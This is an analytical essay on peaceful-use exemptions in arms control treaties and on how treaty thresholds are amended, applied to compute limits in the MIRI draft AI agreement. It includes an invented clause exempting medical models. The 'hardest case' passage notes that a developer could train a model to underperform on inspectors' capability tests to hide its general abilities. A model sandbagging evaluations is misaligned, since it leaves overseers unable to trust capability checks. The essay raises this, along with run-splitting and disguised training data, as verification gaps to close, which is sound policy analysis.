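A numeric threshold works for software when it measures a property that the developer fixes before release and someone else can check. Key length meets both conditions in every copy of a program. Training compute meets them only while inspectors have access to the chips or to reliable records, so the parties to a treaty would have to apply that threshold at data centres rather than at borders. There is no agreed unit for what a program can do or what a researcher may discover. The parties would need to cover these with a description or a list, and have a body that could answer a researcher's question before the work began.

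## Peaceful-use exemptions

Any limit on a dual-use technology also restricts some work the parties want to continue. Drafters therefore add peaceful-use exemptions, which keep certain civilian, scientific or protective activities outside the prohibition or give parties a right to them. The wording determines who decides whether a use is peaceful, who must prove it, and what evidence would reveal diversion to weapons.

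### Purposes written into the definition

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its exemption inside the definition of a chemical weapon, as part of the general purpose criterion. Article II, as published by the OPCW, lists four groups of "purposes not prohibited under this Convention":

- "industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes"
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
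- military purposes that don't use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes"

The words "other peaceful purposes" keep the first group open, so the Convention doesn't have to be amended to cover a new industry. Each government first judges the holders on its own territory. OPCW inspectors then check at declared plants that the declaration is accurate and the work is consistent with the Convention, according to UK government guidance (2016). The holder must show that the stock fits the purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the test of type and quantity as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent.

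#### The dispute over law enforcement

On 26 October 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 700 people, then stormed the building. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants* (2002) cites media reports that the gas killed 115 to 117 hostages, though later counts were higher. Four days after the raid, the health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, an opioid that doctors use as an anaesthetic.

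The gas was hard to classify as a riot control agent because the Convention requires the effects of such agents to "disappear within a short time following termination of exposure". But the exemption covers law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may use some other chemicals too. Supporters of this broad reading point to the drugs that some countries use for executions. On a narrow reading, police may use little besides tear gas.

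Experts were divided at the time. According to the Acronym Institute, Jonathan Tucker of the United States Institute of Peace argued that the Convention clearly distinguishes riot control agents from incapacitants, while Jean-Pascal Zanders of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that it bans purposes, not chemicals. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported fears of a "loophole" that could let governments develop agents for war under cover of police work. The concern applied to the United States as well as Russia, since a Pentagon document had invited companies to research "non-lethal" chemicals for military or police use.

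After 19 years, the parties settled part of the question on 1 December 2021, when they adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*. According to the US State Department, it affirms that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision therefore depends on how people use a chemical, so police may not spray fentanyl into a building even though a surgeon may inject it into a patient.

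Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision doesn't specify which chemicals it covers. According to TASS, he said that about 10,000 such substances exist and that farming and the drug industry use them. This objection is weak because the decision concerns only what police release into the air, not farming or drug manufacturing.

The lack of consensus is a more serious problem. The decision had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021) and passed by 85 votes to 10, after Switzerland said it regretted that consensus seemed impossible and asked for a roll-call vote (Switzerland, 2022). In a 2014 case on whaling, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions adopted without the support of all parties did not count as an agreement on what a treaty means. Russia can use this reasoning to argue that the decision doesn't bind it. The State Department describes the decision as partly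 a response to fears that Russia and Iran were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes, which gave those two states the most reason to reject it.

### A right to peaceful nuclear energy

Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Parties must exercise this right "in conformity with Articles I and II". In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV also commits parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information.

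Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention enrichment. Iran and many other states argue that producing nuclear energy includes making the fuel, and that the text doesn't exclude any stage of that process. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons. In 1968 William Foster, then head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate the treaty if it was under safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspection and accounting.

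The US government has denied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states a right to enrich uranium. Wendy Sherman, its chief negotiator with Iran, said in 2013 that Article IV of the treaty doesn't address enrichment at all. The negotiating history gives this view some support, because Spain proposed mentioning the entire technology of reactors and fuels, and the final text leaves those words out.

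Foster and Sherman don't quite contradict each other, since an activity can be legal without being a right. The difference matters when other governments want the activity to stop. If enrichment is merely legal, they can more easily refuse to sell the equipment, or supply reactors only if a state gives up enrichment, as the United Arab Emirates did in a 2009 agreement with Washington. Even a treaty right gives way to a binding resolution of the UN Security Council, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. Iran rejected the order, citing Article IV.

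No court automatically has jurisdiction over disputes about peaceful use. Each state first decides whether its own programme is peaceful, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a breach of safeguards, and the Security Council can act if no permanent member vetoes. The burden of proof is mainly on the accuser, but a state that hides nuclear work weakens its own position. After the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, Western governments insisted that Iran restore confidence before resuming enrichment.

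Inspectors would notice a diversion if material went missing or a plant enriched uranium beyond any plausible civilian need. But a state can make much progress toward a weapon without doing either, then withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice and keep the technology. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and made weapons from plutonium produced in a reactor it had described as an experimental power station.

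### A permission with a cap

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits both the purpose and the quantity of Schedule 1 chemicals, which are warfare agents and their close precursors. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a party may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, only in types and quantities it can justify, and only up to a fixed maximum. The permitted purposes don't include law enforcement, so police can't use a Schedule 1 chemical even on the broadest reading of Article II.

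A party may never hold more than one tonne in total, and may not acquire more than one tonne in a year, whether by making it, importing it or taking it from old weapons. Without the yearly limit, a party could make a tonne, use it up and make another. The cap is tiny by military standards, since the United States and Russia together declared nearly 68,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Parties must still justify smaller amounts, so a party that holds 50 kilograms without a good reason is in violation.

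The annex also limits where parties may produce the chemicals.

| Place of production | Permitted purpose | Yearly limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four purposes | The national limit of 1 tonne | Declaration, inspection and instruments on site |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | As above |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg each | As above |
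| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | None |

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may not hold more than 500 litres in total. Production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit, which is easier than reconstructing how much the facility has produced. The Convention limits both output and capacity, much as the MIRI draft agreement limits both FLOP and unmonitored chips.

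The party must describe a new small-scale facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work starts. Each year it must also forecast production and then report what it made and used. At the 10-kilogram facilities, inspectors check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical. For example, if staff claim to have used two kilograms to test gas masks, they should have test records that account for it. Inspections at the single small-scale facility have the narrower stated aim of checking that declarations are accurate and that the party stays within the one-tonne limit, although the party must be able to justify its quantities there too.

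The lowest tier in the table leaves a gap, because twenty laboratories could each make 90 grams a year without declaring any of it. The combined 1.8 kilograms would count towards the one-tonne national limit, but the OPCW would have no routine way to learn about it. Negotiators presumably accepted this to spare medical researchers the paperwork.

A later exception for saxitoxin is more precise, specifying the substance, the quantity, the purpose and the one duty it relaxes. This Schedule 1 poison accumulates in shellfish, and laboratories need tiny amounts to test for it. Rautenbach and Kumar note that governments can announce transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic use as late as the time of transfer, instead of giving the usual 30 days' notice. The general rules also adapt well to new chemicals. When the parties added the Novichok agents, the existing declaration rules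 applied without redrafting, as the OPCW (2020) explained to its members.

### Small quantities and submarine reactors

States without nuclear weapons accept inspections under agreements based on the IAEA's 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. Two of its paragraphs let a state ask the agency to exempt material that poses little risk. Paragraph 36 covers plutonium or enriched uranium used in "gram quantities or less" as a sensing component in instruments. It also covers plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that powers spacecraft and gives off too much heat for a practical weapon.

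Paragraph 37 exempts up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and uranium counts according to its enrichment, written as a fraction:

> 20 per cent and above: counted weight = weight × enrichment
>
> below 20 per cent: counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

A state could exempt 125 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent from safeguards, because the fuel would count as one kilogram (125 × 5 × 0.04²) against the state's one-kilogram allowance. At 90 per cent enrichment, about 1.1 kilograms would use up the allowance. The allowance is one-eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, and it applies to the whole state, so opening more laboratories doesn't increase it. The limit for natural uranium is much looser, at ten tonnes, a full significant quantity, presumably because turning it into a weapon would take a great deal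 of further work.

Inspectors don't monitor exempted material, so a diversion may show up only when the exemption ends. Iran imported uranium in 1977 under an exemption. When the exemption ended in 1998, Iran reported that part of the uranium had been lost in processing. In 2003 it admitted that it had used that part in undeclared experiments.

#### Material for permitted military uses

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement therefore lets a state remove material from safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity". The state must promise not to use the material for explosives while it is outside safeguards, and must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting.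 It doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

Here a declaration largely replaces proof, and the quantities are far larger than those in paragraph 37. A submarine with 200 kilograms of uranium-235 in its reactor would carry eight significant quantities of weapons-usable material for as long as it served, which may be more than 30 years.

Canada considered nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but never bought any. Australia and Brazil have since opened talks with the IAEA on arrangements for their own nuclear submarines. Australia plans to acquire submarines with highly enriched fuel under its 2021 partnership with the United States and Britain. The partners say the reactors will arrive as welded units, that nobody could remove the fuel without disabling the vessel, and that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. China objects that the plan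 gives weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, outside normal inspections.

The assurances are fairly strong for a sealed reactor, because diverting its fuel would put a submarine out of service. They would help less in a country that makes its own fuel, as Brazil does. Its reactor would use low-enriched uranium, which is less dangerous, but the uranium would pass through several factories first. The IAEA would have to agree at what point safeguards stop. If they stopped before the fuel was made, the state could hide losses in a military factory.

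### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore promises states without nuclear weapons the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". The exemption is narrow because Article II still forbids these states to acquire nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices". A nuclear-weapon state would carry out the explosion for them under international observation and charge as little as possible.

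India had refused to sign the treaty, so neither Article II nor Article V applied to it. In May 1974 it exploded a device underground and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Canada had warned India three years earlier that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of that condition. India maintained that its purpose was peaceful, and the agreement did not define peaceful purposes. Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

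India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful, but it would have learned the same things from a test meant for weapons. An engineer who can build a nuclear device for digging a canal can also build one for destroying a city, and seismologists can't tell the two explosions apart from their seismic waves. Supplier states responded to the test by coordinating their export controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

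The United States and the Soviet Union closed a similar gap in their bilateral test limits with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976. The 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty applied only to weapon tests, so either side could have evaded it by relabelling a test as peaceful. The 1976 treaty applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could identify each one and confirm that none exceeded 150 kilotons.

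A group was two or more explosions set off no more than five seconds apart, at points that could be connected by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. If a group's total yield was above 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers with instruments. The parties also agreed that developing a new explosive was not a peaceful application and had to take place at a weapons test site.

These rules reduced the military value of the exemption but did not remove the underlying problem. The United States had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1973, after 27 tests. The Soviet Union conducted more than 120 before it stopped in 1988. By then few governments still wanted the exemption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted to keep peaceful explosions, so as a compromise the treaty lets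 a review conference consider permitting them, but only by consensus and without any military benefit. The treaty has not entered into force.

### Exemptions in the MIRI draft agreement

The preamble of the MIRI draft agreement includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their draft has no equivalent of Article IV, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Parties receive only permissions, and other states receive none. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would prevent it from doing what North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and used its existing nuclear facilities to build weapons. But a government might hesitate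 to join an agreement that it could leave only by giving up a large part of its computing industry.

#### Activities named in advance

Article IV of the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. An exemption can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

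In the November 2025 version, the United States and China can each veto an exemption. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. If that council had three or more members, no single government could block an exemption, but the others might also outvote a government whose fears were well founded.

Neither version defines medical technology or sets a maximum for exempt runs. The developer rightly bears the burden of persuading the authority, but the text gives little detail about what the developer has to show. The Director-General might approve one hospital's model and reject another's without breaking any rule. An annex would be a good place to set out the criteria, since the draft leaves many other technical details to annexes.

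An exemption defined only by a label such as "self-driving vehicles" can cover models with very different abilities. A model trained only on road video and steering data probably can't do much besides drive. But Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, has described a research model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. If the exemption covered large-scale training of such a model, the developer could improve the model's general abilities along with its driving.

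Safety evaluations resemble the protective work that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, because both sometimes require researchers to make the dangerous thing to test defences against it. To learn whether an existing model could help with hacking, an evaluator may train it on hacking exercises, which makes it better at hacking. The parties could contain this risk with limits modelled on the convention's one-tonne rule. They could cap the total compute each party uses for such work in a year, confine the work to one or two declared facilities and require evaluators to destroy the altered model after the test.

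#### Small runs

The MIRI draft exempts runs below 10²² FLOP, much as paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 exempts small quantities of nuclear material from IAEA safeguards. The important difference is that paragraph 37 limits the total exempted material in a state, whereas the MIRI draft applies its threshold to each run separately and sets no limit on the total.

A developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and then continue in stages of the same size. On a literal reading of the draft's definition, each stage is a separate post-training run, and none reaches the Monitored Threshold. After 102 stages, the model would have used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could argue that the stages were a single run, but the definition doesn't require that conclusion.

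The hardware limit reduces the danger because the 102 stages would take about two years on the largest set of chips that can go unmonitored. The stages would run much faster in a declared data centre, but inspectors could see them there. The parties could close this loophole with one sentence requiring successive runs on the same model to be counted together.

#### Existing models

The draft also exempts the use of models trained before the agreement, however large. The technical body can demand tests of models that developers create or modify under the agreement, but that provision doesn't cover unchanged older models. The draft acknowledges part of the problem, noting that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better.

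They also wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. The exemption depends on that judgement, which would need to be checked again before an agreement is signed, because developers have since released better models. If it no longer held, the parties would have to monitor what people do with existing models. The history of peaceful nuclear explosions suggests that governments give up an exemption more readily when they have little use for it, but businesses and public services already rely on existing AI models.

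#### Research on particular applications

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications that doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. Such research is "permitted and encouraged", and the examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The exemption is part of the definition, like the permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it depends on both the subject of the research and its effect.

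The test of effect matters because the examples also include "scientific discovery", and a program that designs chemistry experiments might design AI experiments just as well. The draft's Research Controls division would have to decide where the boundary lies. Its auditors might notice that a drug company had hired specialists in language models, or that it kept testing its chemistry program on mathematics.

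A research exemption doesn't authorise a training run. A climate scientist may freely study a new kind of weather model, but needs approval to train it with 3 × 10²² FLOP and may train it only with methods on the approved list. A drafter who wanted to help climate science would have to coordinate the articles on research and training.

#### Sensitive facilities

Article VII allows verification to vary between data centres according to how sensitive they are and how likely they are to be used for AI. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues are thinking of intelligence agencies and armed forces, some of which own large clusters unrelated to AI. They admit that this different treatment could look unfair.

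This exemption is narrower than the one for submarine fuel because some verification continues. If the technical body can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off and let others verify that they stay off, so the burden of providing that assurance falls on the military. It is unclear whether a defence ministry would switch off a cluster because a foreign official had doubts, and the draft gives the technical body no means of forcing it to.

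Lighter monitoring would also have to work quickly. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so monthly visits would be useless without continuous records. Another provision of the draft, which would let the technical body restrict the numerical precision of the chips' operations, could help. Many military simulations use 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. If the owner disabled the shorter formats, a training run of that size would take about six weeks, and inspectors wouldn't have to see the simulation software. The restriction would have to be tamper-resistant, and it wouldn't suit a military that used the cluster to run AI models.

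### An exemption for a large medical model

The clause below is an invented alternative to the words "medical technology". Its purpose test, quantity test and yearly cap come from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A peaceful-use exemption could let a Party apply to train a medical model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body would have to approve the application within 60 days if the Party showed that it met three conditions. First, the model would serve only to diagnose disease, plan treatment or develop medicines, and would need the requested compute for that purpose. Second, the training data would consist of medical images, patient records and biological measurements, apart from at most 10 billion tokens of other data. Third, training would start from random parameters. All of a Party's exempt runs together could use no more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a calendar year. Inspectors would have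 to test the model after each tenth of the run. If it outperformed the agreed reference model on the agreed non-medical tests, the developer would have to stop until the technical body decided whether training could continue. The developer could not publish, transfer, merge or further train the model without new approval.

The reference model would be a model trained on general text with 10²² FLOP. The draft agreement lets anyone train such a model without asking permission, so a medical model with no more general ability would add little to the danger the agreement addresses.

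Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 million body scans. If each scan is 100,000 tokens, the data come to 2 × 10¹³ tokens, and training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, FLOP. The run is above the Strict Threshold, but the model is trained only on scans and should do very badly on tests of programming or planning. The hospitals would get their exemption, and the yearly cap would leave room for seven more runs of that size.

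Suppose a company applies to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked case on 15 trillion tokens and calls it a clinical assistant. Medical text makes up 5 per cent of the data. The run needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the yearly cap allows, but paragraph 1(b) excludes it because the other 14.25 trillion tokens are more than 1,400 times the allowance.

The company can reasonably reply that a clinical assistant has to understand ordinary speech. Google's Med-PaLM (2022), an early success at answering questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was adapted from PaLM, a general language model trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So the company may be sincere about its purpose and still produce a general model, just as a nuclear explosive built to dig a canal would still be a nuclear explosive. Refusing the exemption wouldn't leave doctors without an assistant, because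 the company could use up to 10²³ FLOP to adapt an existing model.

The allowance for other data has to be a fixed amount rather than a percentage, because 5 per cent of the hospitals' 20 trillion tokens would be a trillion, more than three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ten billion tokens, by contrast, is roughly the size of the training set of the much weaker GPT-2 (2019).

A dishonest developer might disguise general text as medical data, for instance by putting programming lessons into fake patient letters. Inspectors could read a random sample. If a share *p* of the documents is disguised, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is:

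> chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the documents were disguised, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1 per cent were disguised, the inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. With 20 trillion tokens and documents of similar length, 0.1 per cent would be 20 billion tokens, twice the allowance. A small team could read 3,000 letters, but the inspectors would also have to recognise a disguised lesson, and patient privacy would limit what foreign staff could read.

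The hardest case is a language model trained only on real patient records. A large hospital system has an enormous number of doctors' notes, which contain arguments, calculations and plans as well as symptoms. The data would satisfy paragraph 1(b), but the model might learn to reason about other subjects. Only the tests in paragraph 3 would reveal this ability, and the developer could train the model to perform poorly on them. Inspectors could respond by briefly training a copy on programming exercises to see whether a hidden ability emerged, but this training might itself need an exemption for safety evaluations.

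The clause also doesn't cover dangers within medicine, since a model could propose poisons without outscoring the reference model on any non-medical test. This gap may be acceptable in an agreement aimed only at superintelligence, but an agreement that also covered chemical and biological weapons would need a separate condition, such as a toxicity filter.

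## Changing the number after signature

The invented clause for medical models caps a party's exempt training at 10²⁵ FLOP a year. As training methods improve, the same cap will allow increasingly capable models, so the parties may want to lower it. How long it takes to lower the cap depends on which part of the treaty contains the number and who may amend that part.

### Where to put a number

Negotiators can write a number into a treaty article, as they did with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Changing it takes an amendment, which governments normally have to ratify, often with their legislatures' approval. An annex can have an easier amendment procedure, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has its tonnage thresholds in one. A technical body can also set a number on its own. The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms of plutonium is not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the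 agency could lower it without any parliament's approval.

Agreed statements vary more in how they take effect. The parties applied the 1978 definition of testing "in an ABM mode" immediately. The 1997 statements on missile speeds needed US Senate approval and never took effect. A legislature may insist on treating a statement as an amendment if it thinks the statement changes what was agreed.

The MIRI draft agreement gives its thresholds in Article II, but Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body modify them. Scher and colleagues included the figures to make the draft more concrete. They expect that a real agreement might leave the figures out, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to later agreements between each state and the IAEA.

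### The chemical annexes and Novichok

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the articles harder to amend than most of the annexes. A proposed amendment to an article goes to a special conference if at least a third of the parties want one. It passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. With 193 parties, at least 97 governments would have to ratify.

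The easier procedure covers changes "of an administrative or technical nature" and every change to the schedules of chemicals. It excludes the rules on challenge inspections, which a party can request at any site it suspects. The steps are as follows:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to report on the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
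3. The recommendation becomes final if no party objects within another 90 days.
4. If a party objects, all the parties decide at their next annual conference, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

The first two periods overlap, so an unopposed change can take effect about 360 days after a party proposes it.

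OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the timeline of a proposal to add two families of Novichok agents to the schedule. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the proposal on 16 October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack. The Director-General reported after 59 days, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, the 90th day. A party then objected, so the proposal went to the conference in November.

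The decision doesn't name that party, but Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia opposed the proposal until other states accepted its list of additions. Russia had dropped one group of chemicals from that list in September, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, making the first change to the schedules since the Convention began. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the effective date for both, 600 days after the first proposal. The objection therefore delayed the change by about eight months, and Russia got most of its list in return for dropping its opposition.

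The delay did little harm because the general purpose criterion already covered Novichok agents. An AI treaty that defined its prohibition by a FLOP threshold would lack that protection, so developers could legally train any model the old threshold allowed until the new one took effect.

### The Montreal Protocol: binding the outvoted

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to reduce their production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. The parties can tighten the treaty's limits by a vote that also binds those who voted against the change, which is rare in arms control.

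The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure applies only to chemicals that the treaty already controls. Expert panels first assess the science and the available substitutes. A proposal must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, with a two-thirds majority of those present. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records that the decision takes effect for all parties six months after the United Nations sends out the notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

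The majority originally also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large industrial economies could together block a change. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, so either group can now block a change but no single country can.

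UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* include a small cut to the cap on HCFCs, which industry used as temporary substitutes for CFCs. Part of each industrialised country's cap was a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the parties lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, that part of the cap fell from 3,100 to 2,800 tonnes. The parties adopted the change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took 14 months.

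The parties to the Montreal Protocol seem never to have needed a vote to adjust its limits, though the possibility of one may have made holdouts easier to persuade. Chemical companies were also already developing substitutes, and scientists could measure the ozone layer, advantages that AI negotiators would lack. An AI treaty that copied the protocol's original voting rule might weight votes by computing power. The United States, which has most of the world's known AI computing power, could then block any change alone. Requiring separate majorities of states with and without large clusters would avoid that, but the United States would have to accept that others could outvote it.

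### Wassenaar: one refusal is enough

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise their export-control lists about once a year. Technical experts discuss members' proposals in Vienna, and a plenary meeting in December adopts those that no member objects to. Each government then changes its own regulations, because the lists aren't binding law. A proposal that fails in December usually has to wait a year, and the members took four years to fix the controls on intrusion software.

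Russia has remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The members have agreed on few major additions since then, so other governments have added controls without waiting for consensus. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. A year later the European Union added items to its common list that Wassenaar members had not agreed on.

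This workaround suits export controls because each government can restrict its own companies' sales. It would work less well for a limit on training. If China blocked a lower threshold, the United States and its allies could still apply it to their own developers, but that would give an advantage to Chinese developers, who would keep the old threshold.

### Powers to change an AI threshold

The MIRI draft agreement allows much faster changes. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of covered chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

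Suppose researchers found a training method that reduced the compute requirement sevenfold, and the Director-General lowered the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the next morning. A developer halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would already be above the new limit, and the draft has no rule for runs in progress. If China or the United States vetoed the change, the old cap would return on day 31. The draft doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change. But Directors-General serve four years and need both governments' support for a second term, so they have a reason not to provoke either.

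Ordinary changes to thresholds also start with the technical body and are open to a veto. The two governments can also amend the articles themselves. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it, and no other party has to ratify it. Other parties can only recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. If the Council didn't expand, two states could impose stricter limits on the rest. Under the Montreal Protocol, they would need two-thirds of the votes to do this.

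The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when better methods or hardware make this necessary. The Commission consults national experts and adopts a new figure, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote, objects within three months. Either institution can extend this period by three more months. No single government has a veto, and either institution can revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

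Scholefield and colleagues note that Biden's executive order gave a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, and that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given one to a state agency. Under SB 53, which California enacted, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

Delegation is easier in these cases than between rivals. The European Commission acts within a union whose members have already accepted majority voting and a common court. Most developers training models above 10²⁵ FLOP are American or Chinese, so the Commission's decisions affect few of the members' own developers. A government gives up much more if it lets a foreign official lower the limit on its own developers.

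### How far a threshold erodes during an amendment

A threshold also weakens while the parties discuss amending it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one of the middle estimates, then by the end of a one-year amendment process a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows capabilities that would have required 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. After a three-year process, it allows capabilities that would have required 216 times the cap, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how low the cap would have to be by the end of the process to allow no more capability than it did at the start.

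| Procedure | Time | Fall in compute needed | Equivalent cap at the end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold change, minimum objection period only | 3 months | 1.6-fold | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| Chemical annex change without an objection | 360 days | 5.9-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Montreal adjustment, as in 1995–96 | 14 months | 8-fold | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Novichok listing | 600 days | 19-fold | 5.3 × 10²² |
| Three-year amendment | 3 years | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

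The final figure is below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to monitor training. These times also begin only when somebody makes a proposal, which may be long after the problem appears.

The parties could allow for the delay by choosing the number they expect to need when the change takes effect. If the process takes one year, they would divide the cap by between 3 and 16, based on the estimates of 3-fold to 16-fold a year. If it takes three years, the divisor would be between 27 and 4,096, a range too wide to be much help. A number based on past rates would also be too strict if the agreement slowed progress.

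If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, it falls only about 14 per cent in 30 days, so the Director-General does not need the emergency power to deal with gradual erosion. The power would be useful after a sudden discovery, or after tests showed that models just below the cap were more dangerous than the parties had thought.

### Speed and consent

Governments have good reasons to refuse a fast procedure. A legislature that ratifies a treaty approves a particular limit, and a later majority might choose one the legislature would have rejected. A lower cap also hurts a country whose developers have plenty of computing power but weaker methods more than a rival whose developers need less compute for the same result, so each side would suspect the other's motives.

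Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments' views of AI are likely to change faster than their views in other fields. Governments will therefore want to keep some control, and they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little.

The OPCW's experience supports this, showing that a majority can bind a state in law and still have trouble getting inspectors into the country. In 2018 a majority created a team to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria, and Russia and Syria called the decision illegitimate. McLeish records that Syria refused the team's coordinator a visa. Two days after the consensus on Novichok, the parties voted 106 to 19 for a budget that included money for the team, and several outvoted states again questioned the decision's legitimacy.

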